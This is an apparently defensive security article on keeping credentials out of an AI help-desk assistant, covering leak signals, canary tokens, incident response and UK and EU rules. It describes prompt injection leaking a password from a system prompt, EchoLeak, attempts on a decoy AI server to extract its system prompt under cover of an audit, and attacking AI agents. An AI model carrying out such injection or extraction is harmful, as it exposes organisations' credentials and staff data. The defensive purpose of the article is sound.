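Conversations saved by AI tools are logs that are easy to forget. tl;dr sec describes ghosttype, a tool that searches those saved by Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app for credentials and checks which credentials still work. Attackers can use such a tool, but security teams can also use it to remove credentials from developers' machines before attackers find them.

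An intruder with administrator rights may try to wipe the log. Sotiropoulos recommends write-once storage, which nobody can alter, for critical systems that have to meet compliance rules. It is also a reasonable choice for an assistant that can start password resets. Write-once storage makes it even more important to keep secrets out of the log, since nobody can delete them later.

### Signals to watch

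In the earlier calculation, a good filter raised about 100 false alarms for each real attack. The company can avoid most of these false alarms by watching for events that have few innocent explanations.

| Signal | Likely innocent cause |
| --- | --- |
| The directory records a login by the service account from anywhere but the broker | Almost none |
| The model requests an administrator's reset | A confused ticket from a real administrator |
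| Somebody changes the system prompt outside the normal process | An urgent repair |
| Someone uses the company's key for the model provider at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar address | A developer working from home |
| Reset requests arrive in a burst | The first morning after a holiday |
| An employee reports a reset link they didn't ask for | A colleague's typing error |

Telling staff where to report puzzling text messages costs almost nothing. If p.shah knows where to report one, the company may find out about an attack that every automatic check allowed.

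Prompts can help reveal an attack. tl;dr sec reports on a decoy AI server the researcher Marco Pedrinazzi left open to the internet. In 32 days it recorded 6,461 events from 324 addresses. Most visitors looked over the server and then sent a greeting or a simple sum to see whether it answered. Some claimed to be conducting a security audit to try to extract the system prompt and environment variables. Pedrinazzi published rules for spotting such requests, but designed them for decoys, where every visitor is suspicious. On a real help desk, they could flag genuine auditors.

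### Canary tokens in the company's own systems

Dragos used canary tokens to catch thieves at model providers, and a company can plant the same kind of decoys in its own systems. For instance, once the emergency administrator password has moved from the wiki to the vault, the company can leave a decoy in its place that opens nothing and raises an alert when anyone tries it. Each place needs a different decoy, so that an alert shows where the password came from. The company could put one decoy only in the assistant's search index. Employees don't read the index directly, so anyone who used that decoy would probably have got it through the assistant.

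The security firm Tracebit has released a free tool that plants decoy credentials in automated jobs on GitHub. According to tl;dr sec, the decoys are Amazon credentials and server keys, placed in the files, environment variables and memory where a thief would look. If someone tries to use one, an alert identifies the project, the job and the address the attempt came from. Tracebit's Alessandro Brucato checked the tool against a campaign that had compromised several products, including LiteLLM, and found that the decoys would have raised alerts. This was the developer's own test, not a case where a victim was warned in time, but the result is credible because the mechanism is simple.

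Decoy credentials reveal a theft only when the thief tries to use them, and attackers have tools for recognising common decoys first. One such tool, CanaryHunter, also blocks connections to the known addresses of canary services. Decoys do not detect misuse at all. The company's own secret scanner may also set off a false alarm if it tests whether the credentials it finds still work.

Decoys may work particularly well against attacks run by AI agents. According to Martin Lee of the security group Cisco Talos, as reported by tl;dr sec, such attackers give up stealth for speed and don't recognise a fake environment. That may not last, since a developer could add a check for decoys to an attacking agent.

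### When a credential may have leaked

Suppose a wiki page about outages contains a decoy password, which gives no access, and a real server password that an engineer added. If somebody tries the decoy, whatever exposed it has probably exposed the real password too.

1. **Revoke and replace the credential.** The team changes the server password straight away and ends any sessions that are already open, because an intruder may stay logged in after the password changes. They do the same for every other credential on the page.
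2. **Suspend the tool.** A new password doesn't stop misuse, so the team switches off resets and outgoing replies until they know what happened. The assistant can send a fixed message asking people to phone the IT staff.
3. **Trace the text that caused the leak.** The log shows which conversations retrieved the page, and from those the team finds the ticket. They look for the same text in other tickets, the wiki and stored memory, since one remaining copy could start the attack again. Nobody should paste the ticket into another AI assistant to analyse it.
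4. **Look for use of the credential.** The search has to start in August, when the password went onto the page, and not at 14:10. The team looks for unfamiliar logins, new accounts, changed permissions and rules that forward mail. An intruder who has created another administrator account no longer needs the stolen password.
5. **Notify those affected.** This may include staff, customers, the model provider and the data protection regulator. Employees also need to know why resets have stopped.
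6. **Revise the threat model.** The team adds the route, fixes it, puts the attack into the test collection and runs the tests again before switching the tools back on.

The team will often have to replace a credential without knowing whether it leaked. As an illustration, suppose the chance of a leak is 1 per cent, the harm would be £500,000 and replacing the credential costs £500 in staff time. The expected loss from doing nothing is £5,000, ten times the cost of replacement. Replacing a credential usually costs much less than the damage an intruder with administrator rights could do, and a vault lowers the cost further. Replacement becomes expensive when nobody knows which programs will stop working without the old password, so the company should list them beforehand.

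The company also has to authorise the person on call to revoke an administrator's credential and shut down a service without waiting for a director's approval, in case an alert comes at night. It can rehearse by having somebody try a decoy credential without warning, then timing each step of the response.

### Who is responsible

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives the clearest division of duties. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system, a System Operator deploys one within its own infrastructure, and one organisation can be both. The model provider is a Developer. The company rents the provider's model but built and deploys the assistant, so it is both and can't leave the Developer's duties to the provider.

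| Subject | Model provider | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaknesses nobody can fix | Tell the company about them | Include them in the threat model and tell staff |
| Permissions | Has no control over them | Grant only what the assistant needs |
| Testing | Test the model before release and share the findings | Test the whole assistant before staff use it |
| New versions | Give notice and, ideally, early access | Repeat the tests and tell staff beforehand |
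| Records | Document the model | Record prompt changes, and log system and user actions |
| Incidents | Keep a tested plan and help those affected | Keep a tested plan and help those affected |

Prompt injection is an example of a weakness that nobody can fix. Only the company knows that its assistant is connected to a staff directory.

The Code doesn't specify who within the company does each job. One named person should own the assistant's threat model and have the authority to delay a release. A senior person should sign for the residual risk, preferably someone who would have to explain a breach. The developer who pasted a password into the prompt made a mistake, but if one person can put a password into production without a check, the company's release process is also at fault.

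### The UK Code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published the Code in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. The Code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but it is voluntary, so the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

Provision 2.6, which matters most for administrator credentials, requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". The original service account, with rights over the whole directory, would not have met this requirement.

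Provisions 3.1 to 3.4 cover threat modelling. Under 3.1, organisations shall analyse threats and manage the risks, and 3.1.3 lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose defences. Under 3.2, developers shall tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators shall then tell users. Under 3.3, an operator should get assurance that any outside organisation responsible for a risk can deal with it. For the service desk, this includes the model provider. Provision 3.4 recommends continuous monitoring and warns of residual risk.

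The Code is less helpful about what to look for. Provision 3.1 gives three examples of attacks: corrupting training data, recovering sensitive information about that data from a model's answers, and working out whether the data included a particular record. Testing for these would not lead a team to a password in a system prompt. The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but the word "credential" doesn't appear in the Code.

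Sotiropoulos's more practical implementation guide recommends a formal review of a chatbot's threat model before each major deployment. For permissions, it suggests giving a security specialist a list of every connection the system has and asking what harm it could do with them, including by using them in the wrong order. The specialist might then catch a sequence such as changing an employee's phone number and then sending a reset link.

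It covers credentials in less detail, but it recommends documenting how an organisation manages its secrets and backing up a chatbot's prompts and model access details. If those details include the API key, the backup is another place where a credential is stored.

In one example, the guide rates indirect injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low risk for a chatbot that summarises internal documents. The low rating may be right if outsiders can't add anything to those documents, but otherwise it could mislead. EchoLeak worked against an internal assistant because a stranger's email could get into the assistant's search results.

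*Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that some of the people the UK government consulted wanted the Code to be compulsory. The government kept to its plan for a voluntary code followed by an international standard, which 80 per cent of the 116 respondents to the question had supported. Only 45 per cent thought the draft gave enough detail, which is partly why the guide exists.

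ETSI turned the Code into a technical specification in April 2025 and into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. The upgrade involved consulting the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). The standard's provisions are nearly the same as the Code's, and the government will update the Code to match, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

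ETSI set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national standards bodies to adopt its standard. The deadline doesn't oblige any company to follow the standard. The Estonian standards body's record of the standard lists no underlying directive or regulation.

A contract can make the standard binding, though. The AI Standards Hub says organisations can cite it in their requirements for suppliers, so the service desk's owner could require its model provider to meet it. Checking that the provider does is harder, because ETSI was still developing its method for assessing conformity in January 2026, according to techUK.

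### What is voluntary and what is binding in late 2026

| Rule | Status | Does it apply to the service desk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK Code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires them | Only if the company chooses or agrees to follow them |
| UK data protection law | Binding | Yes, because the assistant handles staff records |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law in late November | Possibly, if the company provides technology services to others |
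| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Binding since 11 September 2026 | Probably not, but it may apply to makers of the software it uses |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with most security duties limited to high-risk systems | Probably only in part |
| US guidance from NIST | Voluntary for private companies | Only by choice |
| US state laws on data breaches | Binding | If a breach exposes residents' personal data |

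Data protection law is the law most likely to matter after a leak. In the UK, an organisation normally has to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A stolen administrator password may not be personal data, but it can give access to staff records, so the organisation needs to find out quickly whether anyone has used it.

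The UK bill would also require technology providers to notify customers about significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires manufacturers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours about severe incidents and about flaws that attackers are already exploiting (Business Quarter, *EU cyber reporting rules enter force*, 2026). A company that built an assistant only for its own staff hasn't put a product on the market, so the rules probably don't apply to it, though they may apply to the supplier of its ticketing software.

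An IT help desk assistant is also unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. ETSI notes that System Operators can be "deployers" under the Act, and can become "providers", which have heavier duties, if they change a system. A company that uses the same assistant to screen job applicants should take legal advice, because recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

The United States relies more on general law. Every state requires companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data, though definitions and deadlines differ by state. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company whose poor security makes its promises to consumers deceptive. Private companies don't have to follow NIST's cyber profile for AI, but ETSI has mapped its standard to the profile, which may help companies that work in both Europe and the United States.

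None of the binding rules in the table specifically forbids putting an administrator's password in a system prompt. They mostly apply after something has gone wrong, or require "appropriate" security without defining it for a chatbot. A company that ignored the voluntary Code might still have trouble explaining to a regulator why its security was appropriate.
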